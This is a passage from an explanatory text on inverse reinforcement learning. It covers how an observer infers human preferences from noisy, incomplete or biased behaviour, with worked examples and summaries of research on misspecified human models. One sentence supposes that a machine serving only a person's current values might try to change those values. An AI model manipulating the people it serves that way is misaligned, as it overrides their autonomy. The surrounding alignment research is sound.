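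With real robots, the intruder had 30 minutes to listen and reach the goal. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with the full method, 4 of 10 with the shortcut and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. Ten runs per method are too few to show that the full method is better than the shortcut. The simulations give stronger support because the full method's advantage grew as the researchers added noise.

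Expectation maximisation can be slow and can converge to a local optimum. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, therefore sum over the hidden paths and adjust the rewards directly to maximise the posterior probability. This produces a single reward function rather than a full posterior.

In a test of the method, a robot arm learned to sort onions by watching a person. The person picked up each onion, inspected it, and put it in a bin if it was blemished or back on the conveyor if not. The robot's vision software got about 30 percent of its readings wrong, and people walking past hid an average of four steps in each of the 12 demonstrations. The sensor model accounted for these errors, and a separate parameter, β, accounted for the person's own.

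The robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with the rewards from each method. The older method used expectation maximisation, and the researchers had given it the same model of camera errors.

| | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions put in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left out of the bin | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left out of the bin | 7 | 9 |

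The new method sorted 41 of 50 onions correctly and the older one 31. It also learned more than ten times faster. Each method sorted only one batch, and one batch had 30 blemished onions while the other had 25. Some mistakes may have come from the robot misidentifying onions as it sorted them, rather than from the rewards it had learned.

More recent work avoids summing over paths. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) assumes that the observer has calibrated the sensor and knows the distribution of its errors. The observer can then correct averages instead of individual readings. For example, if independent errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of the squared readings will be too high by 0.01, so the observer subtracts that amount. The method looks for a cost function (the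 negative of a reward function) under which the corrected averages describe optimal behaviour.

Wang and colleagues formulate this search so that it cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. They prove that, with enough demonstrations and a fine enough approximation, the expert's behaviour becomes optimal under the recovered costs. They tested the method on a simulated heating system with two unknown cost weights, scaled to form a vector of length 1. After 512 demonstrations, the average error was about 0.02 at all three noise levels. The method does not need the Boltzmann model, but it assumes that the expert makes no mistakes, which would not describe Harriet well.

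### Records that leave things out

A record can be accurate and still omit what the person was responding to. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who always choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the data omit blood pressure, an observer may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time, though the same data would fit doctors who never make a mistake.

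Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors to have been right. Their program first learns one reward function for all patients. Then, for each patient's stay, it looks for the smallest changes to the rewards that would make the recorded treatments look nearly optimal.

In real intensive-care data on patients with low blood pressure, the shared reward function matched 63.2 percent of treatment decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89.4 percent. The rise is not evidence of missing information, because the program fits the adjustments to those same decisions. The size of the adjustments is more informative. It was 13.7 when the program was given only how much time had passed and 5.6 when it was also given 14 clinical measurements. Adding only measurements that predicted treatment poorly hardly changed the size. The method cannot distinguish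 missing information from doctors' mistakes as the cause of the remaining 5.6, because it assumes that the doctors were nearly always right.

Video usually leaves out the actions, since it shows where a hand went but not the commands that would make a robot's arm do the same. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) had a robot learn a reward from such observations while it learned to predict the results of its own actions. In under 40 minutes, the robot learned to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere with 82 percent success. A program that copied recorded actions reached 12 percent with the same amount of practice and demonstration.

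### When only the result is visible

In the most extreme case, the observer sees none of the behaviour. Suppose Robbie starts work in Harriet's flat and finds an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. Harriet avoids the vase on 99 percent of her walks across the room if she cares about it, and by chance on 80 percent if she doesn't. After one walk, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares from 0.5 to only 0.55. After ten walks, the vase would survive with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 if she cares and 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 if she doesn't, so finding it intact raises the probability that she cares to 0.89.

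Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this idea into a general method. The sensor model adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state:

P(present state | θ) = Σ P(path | θ), over all paths that end in that state

Their program finds the reward function that makes the present state most probable, assuming the person chose by the Boltzmann model. The robot then combines this reward with the task it has been given. The researchers tested the method in five small simulated worlds, telling the robot where the person had started.

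| What the robot finds | What it infers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| An intact vase on the person's direct route | Broken vases are bad | Walks round the vase |
| An intact toy train, running on its track | Breaking the train is bad, but its position does not matter | Keeps out of the train's way |
| Two apples in a basket that was empty at the start | Apples belong in baskets | Picks more apples, though nobody told it to |
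| A running train and one battery fewer than at the start | A running train is worth a battery | Puts in the other battery when the train needs it |
| An intact vase far from the person's route | Almost nothing about vases | Breaks the vase on the way to its own goal |

A simpler way to prevent damage is to penalise the robot for changing things. Shah and colleagues tried two such penalties, and both kept the robot from breaking the distant vase. Neither led it to pick apples. Both also penalised using up a battery, since that counts as a change, so the robot kept the train running only when that was part of its stated task.

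The robot broke the distant vase because the person had never had a reason to go near it, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that they cared about it. The robot avoided this vase when the researchers did not tell it where the person had started, because it then had to consider starting points from which the shortest route went through the vase. A person who started at one of those points must have taken care to go around it. The robot behaved better here with less information about the past, but only because it considered walks that had never happened.

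The robot also needs to know how long the person has been there. If it assumes too short a time, almost any preference could explain what it finds. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, since the vase has apparently survived even longer, but it underestimates how much the person wanted to achieve their goals. For example, if it assumes the person took 100 steps to gather two apples, they will not seem to want apples much.

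The original program also needed a list of relevant features and a complete model of how its tiny worlds worked. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned models that work backwards from the present state. In simulations of moving robots, their program could reproduce a skill after seeing a single state from a performance of it.

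Neither version can detect a preference that people have done nothing to satisfy. Shah and colleagues point out that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it does so without their help. A robot that inferred preferences from the effects of human effort would therefore not learn that people care about oxygen.

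## Can the data tell a preference from a mistake?

In every method so far, someone had to specify how people go wrong. In the Boltzmann model, large errors are rarer than small ones. Evans and colleagues' program could infer how strongly a person favours the present, but only because they had given it a formula for temptation. Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so an observer would do better to learn from behaviour both what people want and how they fail to get it.

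### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no observer can tell a preference from a mistake without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and carelessness. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

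Suppose Robbie knows exactly what Harriet would do in every possible situation, including that she buys durian at the ice-cream counter. All of these explanations fit:

| What Harriet wants | How she chooses | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Good ice cream, and she likes durian | Tries to get what she wants, with some lapses | A few |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | None |
| To do exactly what she does | Always takes the most rewarding action | None |
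| To do anything but what she does | Always takes the least rewarding action | Every action |
| The reverse of the first row, so she hates durian | Tries to get what she wants least, with some lapses | Almost every action |

Any other reward function would also fit Harriet's behavior, because her planner might ignore the reward. Watching her in a second market could show whether she was avoiding mud or left turns, but watching her in more situations will not identify her reward function here, because Robbie already knows what she would do in all of them.

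The last row has a simple form in the Boltzmann model. Harriet buys durian with probability 0.88 if it is worth +10 to her and β is 0.2, and just as often if it is worth −10 and β is −0.2, because the probability depends only on the product of β and the durian's value. Researchers who use the model assume that β is positive, and they cannot test this assumption with the data. If Robbie starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the first explanation over the second, the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a thousand purchases.

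In Bayesian terms, the sensor model for a reward function is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Robbie cannot calculate it without a prior over planners, P(p).

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Applying a planner to its reward function produces the behaviour, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The three middle rows of the table come close to this limit, because they require only the program for the behaviour and a few extra lines, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program would do". The program for the last row is the program for the first row with two minus signs added.

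They then argue that a sensible account of a person's preferences and biases would be much longer, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear the arguments.

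This second part is only a conjecture, and its weakness is that a long explanation can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. Any program that reproduced everything Harriet does might have to contain her real desires and biases, just as a short program for predicting eclipses would probably contain the law of gravity. Even then, simplicity would not reliably rule out the reversed explanation, because "choose the lowest" is as short as "choose the highest".

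### The chocolate auction

Some ambiguities are harder to dismiss than the idea that Harriet is trying to get ice cream she hates. Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number on people's judgements, is formally very close to a taste. He uses the example of a chocolate auction to show why.

The bidder values their favourite kind of chocolate at €40 and the other at €30. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid what the chocolate is really worth to you. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0, then describes the milk chocolate as "sweet" or the dark chocolate as "sour". Robbie sees these bids:

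| Number mentioned | Bid for milk chocolate | Bid for dark chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The obvious explanation is that the bidder prefers milk chocolate and that anchoring shifts each bid by €10. Another possibility is that the bidder enjoys naming prices close to a number they have just heard and values this enjoyment at €10, in which case the bids contain no mistake.

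The bidder might even prefer dark chocolate. If "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and "sour" takes €10 off, someone who values milk at €30 and dark at €40 will make the same bids. The words could be biasing the bids, or they could be changing how much the bidder enjoys the chocolate.

So there are two explanations for the effect of the number and three for the difference between the chocolates, or six combinations. Choosing one of them takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information that the bids do not contain. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the general point that people's preferences and biases together contain more information than all their behaviour. Which explanation is right matters to anyone buying the bidder a present. Dark chocolate would be better if the words only distorted the bids, but milk chocolate with its description would be better if "sweet" adds to the pleasure.

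It might help to let the bidder choose which number the auctioneer mentions. Someone who enjoys naming nearby prices should ask for 0, so that they can enjoy doing so while bidding less. Someone who knows about anchoring and wants to avoid it should ask for the price they already had in mind. If the bidder does the latter, most people would conclude that anchoring is a bias. But someone could still explain it as a preference by adding a second one, for hearing one's own valuation read out. This seems far-fetched only because we already know a lot about what people enjoy, and Robbie would have to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the bids.

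### The poker hand

In a case from Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer is unsure what the person believes. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. She loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She can call, which means paying to compare hands, or fold and let him win.

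Alice may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win as much as possible.

| What Alice wants | If she judges by the cards | If she judges by Bob's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | Calls | Folds |
| To let Bob win | Folds | Calls |

Suppose Robbie initially assigns probability 0.9 to her wanting money and, independently, 0.7 to her judging by the cards. When she calls, the probability that she wants money rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) = 0.95. If Robbie had thought both ways of judging equally likely, it would have stayed at 0.9.

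Robbie could learn more from a hand in which Alice can see Bob's cards, as long as she wants the same thing in both hands. Robbie could also learn from how she reasons. She wants the money if she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, but she wants Bob to win if she estimates it from his manner and calls when it is below one half. Reading her reasoning from her brain would require knowing what the brain's signals represent. Robbie could also ask her, but people have good reasons to hide both their poker strategies and their attractions.

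### Learning biases from many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few assumptions could supply the missing information. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, because someone who always pursues the opposite of what they want also plans consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

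Their simulated people walked through random mazes containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to temptation, planned around it, looked only a short way ahead, or underestimated or overestimated their chance of slipping. Each of these six types also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. A neural network acted as the planner, learning to predict what a person would do from a maze and a reward function.

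When the program was given the rewards for 7,000 mazes, it trained the network on those mazes, then looked for the rewards that best explained behaviour in 1,000 others. When it relied on the assumption of near-rationality instead, it first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The score is the reward a machine could collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

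| What the program assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Consistent planning, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Consistent planning, close to rational | 86.4% |
| Consistent planning only | 2.6% |

The last row confirms Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. The rewards from this version were almost worthless, yet in new mazes it predicted 72 percent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version that assumed near-rationality.

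Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the neural network was only an approximate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner and assumed a perfect person, the score for people who did plan perfectly rose from about 87 to 98 percent. The exact planner also scored at least 96 percent for four of the five kinds of biased person without noise, even though it wrongly assumed they were perfect. But it scored only 9 percent for people who followed the Boltzmann model. A better network would reduce the accuracy lost when learning the planner, but these tests used only simulated people.

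In the chocolate auction, assuming that bidders are nearly rational rules out the possibility that they are trying to get the chocolate they like least. But this assumption would not help Robbie recognise anchoring, and could even mislead Robbie, because a bidder who enjoys naming prices near the anchor makes no mistakes and so is closer to rational than one with a bias.

Knowing the bidder's preferences in another task helps more. Suppose the auctioneer mentions 60 and sells an envelope containing €35 in cash, and the person bids €45. If Robbie knows that the person wants only money, he can tell that the extra €10 is a mistake and allow for the same mistake in the chocolate bids. But someone has to confirm that the person gets no pleasure from saying "45". Robbie also has to assume that anchoring is equally strong for cash and chocolate, which the experiment with chocolate and wine makes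 doubtful.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a more specific version of near-rationality called *resource rationality*. It assumes that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, so many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. Acting from habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. An observer can build this assumption into the prior over planners. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues wrote a program that models people as planning for a while, acting, then planning again. It can infer people's goals even when they fail to reach them.

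This assumption excludes someone who puts effort into getting what they hate. If people save effort by starting from a number they have just heard, it would also favour explaining their answers by anchoring rather than by a taste for nearby numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to explain human biases in general as good uses of limited resources. They add that explaining biases by the environments in which people evolved assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

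### Asking people about their mistakes

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which desires are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, and that they could not have learned these *normative assumptions* from observation alone. A machine might get such assumptions by asking people.

Armstrong considers what would happen if people gave a machine a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias". In his optimistic scenario, the machine learns from the examples roughly what preferences and biases are, and can then learn much more from psychology papers and novels. Without the examples, it would treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, reuse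 part of the emotion of disgust. The machine would then make large errors in cases the examples didn't cover, and greater intelligence would not help.

Language models make the optimistic scenario more plausible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these models, by imitating human writing, seem to have learned how people use many evaluative words. A model that has learned what people call a mistake has much of the information that behaviour lacks. That information comes from human judgements, so this is consistent with the impossibility result. The model may also learn the errors in those judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people overlooked their own biases, or gave different accounts of their values depending on the order of the questions.

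Robbie needs a separate sensor model to learn from what people say about their mistakes. Suppose Robbie explains anchoring to the bidder and offers a chance to change the bid. If a biased bidder would accept with probability 0.8 and one who enjoys numbers near the anchor would accept with probability 0.1, accepting raises the probability of bias from 0.5 to 0.89. But Robbie could not have learned 0.8 and 0.1 from the bids.

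In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People favour the present more in their actions than in what they say they want. If the same preferences lie behind both, the difference must come from bias. Martin expects this to reduce the number of labelled examples a machine needs, but not to zero. The comparison cannot reveal a bias that affects actions and approval equally, or show which of the two is closer to the preference. Someone who eats donuts but praises a vegetarian café may be giving in to temptation, or may just want to sound healthy.

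### Whether there is a fixed preference to find

All these attempts to separate preferences from mistakes assume that the person already has definite preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often construct their preferences when they need them. In their account, a person first judges the options by several values, then decides how to weigh those values in the situation, and then chooses. When Harriet wavers over durian because of the other passengers on the bus, she would be weighing her values afresh, not misreading a single number.

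People's values also adapt to what is available, drift, or change deliberately, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes a tradition in economics that treats satisfying preferences as a suitable proxy for welfare. The proxy is less convincing if a preference depends on when and how someone asks about it.

A defender of the Bayesian method can answer that θ can be anything that gives probabilities to behaviour, including a set of values whose weights depend on the situation, and not only a fixed utility function. Suppose Harriet buys durian on 88 percent of days when she walks home and 30 percent of days when she takes the bus. If she does both equally often, a model with one fixed utility for durian would predict 59 percent on both kinds of day. Ten days of each kind would typically favour a model with separate weights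 by about 40 to 1, so data can show that a person's preferences depend on context.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this answer. They think that when a person is only learning what they like, a machine can reasonably aim for what that person would prefer if better informed. They also see no inherent problem with using an ordinary reward function in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh quality against cost. Buying an ice cream would usually be such a setting.

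But allowing more kinds of preference also allows more explanations of the same behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, an unrestricted utility function could assign 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else. Such a function describes the Harriet who wants to do exactly what she does, and only further assumptions can rule her out.

Another answer is to build a utility function where none exists. *Full toy model for preference learning* does this for an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes. The strength of the robot's preferences varies with the wording of the question, and some of them conflict. The procedure averages over the wordings and then applies the robot's preferences about its own preferences, for example that eggs and cubes should matter equally. Some values in the resulting utility function come from the procedure rather than the robot's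 preferences. For example, the robot has no view on how eggs on the conveyor belt compare with eggs elsewhere, so the procedure has to set the two averages equal. At one stage, this alone gives a positive value to an egg on part of the belt.

A Bayesian observer could also let θ change over time and estimate what Harriet valued at each date. The data would still not show which date's values a machine should serve, and a machine that served only her current values might try to change them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow standards for what makes a good assistant. It would still have to learn the person's preferences, among other things. If Harriet were torn between the flavour of durian and the comfort of the other passengers, such an assistant would tell her what it knew about both and let her choose.

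## How much harm does a wrong sensor model do?

An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which account of human error is right, so every sensor model is partly a guess. It is also always somewhat wrong, because people are more complicated than any model in use. Some errors are harmless, but others lead the observer to conclude the opposite of the truth, and more data of the same kind can make the harm worse.

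### Ten refusals and one taste

Harriet tries one spoonful of durian, finds it unpleasant, and declines durian on her next ten visits. She learns nothing more about durian between visits, so all ten refusals are based on that one spoonful. Robbie knows that she has had only one spoonful. He infers from her first refusal that it was unpleasant and puts the probability that she likes durian at 0.222. The other nine refusals don't change that probability.

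Another observer assumes that Harriet knows her taste and makes independent slips with β = 0.2. Under that assumption, she would decline durian with probability 0.119 if she liked it and 0.832 if she did not, so each refusal multiplies the odds that she likes it by 0.143. After ten refusals, even odds have become

0.143¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000036

or about four in a billion.

The first observer, at 0.222, would recommend risking a whole cone if Harriet will make at least two more visits. The second would recommend it only if she had more than 200 million visits ahead of her. If she ate a cone anyway and loved it, the second observer would have to see her buy durian 12 times before thinking it more likely than not that she liked durian.

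### What more data does

The second observer's mistake is an example of a general result. Suppose there are two candidate preferences, θ₁ and θ₂. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns the product of likelihood ratios into a sum:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln( P(oᵢ | θ₁) / P(oᵢ | θ₂) )

If the observations are independent and come from the same process, the average term in this sum settles down to D₂ − D₁, where

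D = Σ P(o) × ln( P(o) / P(o | θ) )

Here P(o) is the true probability of each observation. D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a candidate's predictions are from the true probabilities. The sum grows in proportion to the number of observations, so almost all the probability ends up on the candidate with the smallest divergence. If the sensor model is correct, the true preference has a divergence of zero, and no other candidate can have a smaller one. If the model is wrong, a false preference may have the smallest divergence, and the observer then becomes certain of it.

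Suppose Harriet likes durian, knows it, and buys it on 88 percent of the days when the shop has any. The tub is empty on half of all days, so Robbie sees her buy durian on only 44 percent of visits. Robbie does not know that the tub is ever empty, and expects 88 percent if she likes durian and 17 percent if she does not. The observed 44 percent fits the second prediction better. After 20 typical visits, Robbie's odds are more than 1,000 to 1 that she dislikes durian. In the paperclip example, the machine could not learn the true value because its prior had ruled it out, but here the true preference started with a probability of one half and the sensor model alone drove it towards zero.

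### Errors that standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors a learner can make and still infer a good enough reward function from unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards for "good enough" requires the learned reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

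| Model the observer assumes | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann model, applied to each action | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness, which plays the same part as β |

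An observer who only wants to know which option is best can therefore use the Boltzmann model even if its formula for mistakes is wrong. Suppose Harriet picks the worse of two flavours 10 percent of the time, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 0.2 will conclude that her preferred flavour is better by ln(9) / 0.2 ≈ 11 units, whether the true difference is 1 or 40. This observer would bring her the right flavour but could badly misjudge how far she would walk for it.

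A wrong β greatly changed what Robbie concluded from a single durian cone, but Robbie had only that one observation, and the utilities were fixed. If a learner has unlimited data and can choose any scale for the rewards, a wrong β only multiplies them all by the same factor.

### Why a slightly wrong discount rate can matter

The results in the table depend on the observer knowing how much the person discounts later rewards and what each action leads to. If the observer is wrong about either, none of the three models meets even the weaker standard for every possible reward function. The 2023 paper left open whether a small error in these assumptions would cause only a small error in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that it can cause a large one.

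Measuring the harm from a wrong sensor model requires a measure of how different two reward functions are. Comparing reward values directly is misleading, because doubling every reward changes the values but not the preferences. The measure used here first removes differences that cannot affect how policies rank, then rescales each reward function to the same size and compares what is left. The result is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions score near 0.5, which means they are roughly unrelated.

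They prove that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the distance between the learned and the true reward function can be 0.5 or more. The reason is that an observer can shift reward between one moment and the next without changing what the person would do, but only at one particular exchange rate. Suppose Harriet values a reward tomorrow at 0.9 of the same reward today, while Robbie thinks she values it at 0.95. Her choices show that durian is worth 2 units more to her than vanilla overall. All of the following explanations fit if Robbie's figure is right:

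| Effect of durian today | Effect tomorrow | Total at 0.95 | Total at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| +97 | −100 | +2 | +7 |
| −93 | +100 | +2 | −3 |

If tomorrow's effect arrives whatever she does in the meantime, her later choices will not reveal it, so Robbie might settle on the last row. If he later learned the correct discount factor and used it to plan for her, he would keep her away from durian. With larger numbers in the first two columns, a smaller error in the discount factor would cause the same reversal.

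A false assumption about the outcomes of actions has a similar effect. Suppose a person who steps right on a slippery floor is equally likely to move right, up and right, or down and right. A reward of 1 for each move gives an average of 1, but so does −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. An observer cannot tell these rewards apart on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, the first would favour stepping right and the second would penalise it.

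Skalse and Abate also prove that, in any model where behaviour varies smoothly with reward, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. With β = 0.2, if Harriet prefers durian by 0.001 units, she buys it on 50.005 percent of visits. If some unrelated influence lowered that to 49.995 percent, the observer would infer the opposite preference, an error of 1 on Skalse and Abate's scale. Considering only large rewards does not help, because two large utilities, such as 100.001 and 100, can still be nearly equal.

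This theorem is less alarming than it sounds. The measure compares a loss with the largest loss possible in the same situation, so confusing two nearly equal flavours counts as a total error even though Harriet would hardly notice. The result about discounting is harder to dismiss, but it also describes the worst case, where a single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. If Robbie's prior makes it very unlikely that an ice cream takes 93 units from Harriet today and gives her 100 tomorrow, he will probably not choose that explanation. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such cases in advance could restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward function is not among those ruled out.

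### When better models bring better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also start with a negative result. They show that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there is a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the observer's model, but whose true rewards are very far from those the observer infers. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data and leaving neighbouring actions alone, so real people are unlikely to behave this way.

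They then prove that such cases cannot occur under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for chocolate rises, someone who already prefers it to vanilla must not switch to vanilla. If both the real person and the observer's model meet the condition, then

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between model and person

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error in proportion.

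Hong and colleagues also derive an upper bound on this divergence when the person's discount factor differs from the assumed one. The bound shrinks as the two factors get closer, but it can be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound is 40. The divergence between someone who takes an action 99 percent of the time and someone who takes it 1 percent of the time is only 4.5.

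This seems to contradict the result that even a tiny error in the discount factor can be disastrous. The results differ mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, while the example of durian's effects today and tomorrow depends on many reward functions fitting equally well. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity does not hold.

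Their experiments support the hopeful view, but each problem had only one unknown number. In small grids, that number was the reward for reaching a goal, and the simulated people underestimated their chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, it was the position of the landing pad. The researchers recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play was wrong about where they were trying to land. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the observer's model, the error fell steadily, with no sign that a small flaw in the model caused a large error.

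### Wrong assumptions about the options

Robbie's mistake about the empty tub was thinking that Harriet had an option she did not have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks they also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

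Freedman and colleagues measured the harm by simulating people walking across grids that contained lava. Each person demonstrated the best path available to them. A robot then inferred the person's rewards, but assumed a different set of available paths. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The table shows how many points the robot lost on average, compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Each row summarises 24 cases.

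| Could the person take the best path? | Paths the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Left some out and added others | −0.001 |
| No | Added some | 0.23 |
| No | Left some out and added others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, but in one case in the last row the loss was almost 25 points. The worst errors happened when the person had only bad paths to choose from. Suppose both of someone's paths are long and cross lava, and they take the slightly better one. If the robot does not know about the path they rejected, but thinks they could have taken several short, safe ones, their choice looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that they prefer lava and longer paths.

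The first two averages cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would choose the same path from either set of options. If the robot loses some reward by assuming set A when the truth is set B, it gains the same amount by assuming B when the truth is A. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected loss is zero. Real mistakes may not be so balanced. In a further test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as someone might on hearing the word "goal", and the robot lost 0.67 points because it did not account for this.

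Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming many options, because the worst errors happen only when the robot overlooks some of the real ones. This advice reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since Robbie included all of Harriet's real options and still went wrong by assuming she could choose durian on days when there was none.

### Biases that help the observer

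*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) finds that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one, provided that the observer models the bias correctly. People with different preferences often act the same way if they are rational, but a bias can make them act differently.

In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four reward functions, and how far ahead the driver planned was varied. The driver who planned furthest ahead merged between two other cars under all four reward functions. Short-sighted drivers did the same unless they cared a great deal about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. An observer guessing at random would give the true reward function a probability of 25 percent.

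| How many steps ahead the driver planned | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 small random worlds with 64 candidate reward functions each. They tested eight kinds of departure from rationality, including random noise, excessive optimism and several forms of short-sightedness. With enough data, every kind except a distorted view of gains and losses made people more informative than rational people at one or more levels. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

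An observer who does not know about the bias gets no such benefit. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed the Boltzmann model for people with other biases, its conclusions were often worse than the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The Boltzmann observer infers from this that the larger reward is not much better. Conclusions were also worse than the prior in the bandit simulations when the observer mistook learners for people who knew their tastes.

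An observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength usually got much better results than one who assumed the Boltzmann model. Short-sighted people may discount the future steeply or ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and an observer who confused the two still did better than one who ignored short-sightedness altogether. These results are averages over simulated people and a limited list of candidate rewards, so they do not conflict with Skalse and Abate's worst cases. They suggest that an observer should try to find out what kind of mistakes a person makes before estimating their exact size.

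### Noticing that something is wrong

The posterior narrows whether or not the sensor model is right, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model is correct. An observer can check the model by predicting choices that were not used for learning. After 20 visits, Robbie is almost sure that Harriet dislikes durian and so expects her to buy it on 17 percent of later visits, but she buys it on 44 percent. The average log loss of these predictions is 0.89, worse than the 0.69 that Robbie would get by always predicting 50 percent.

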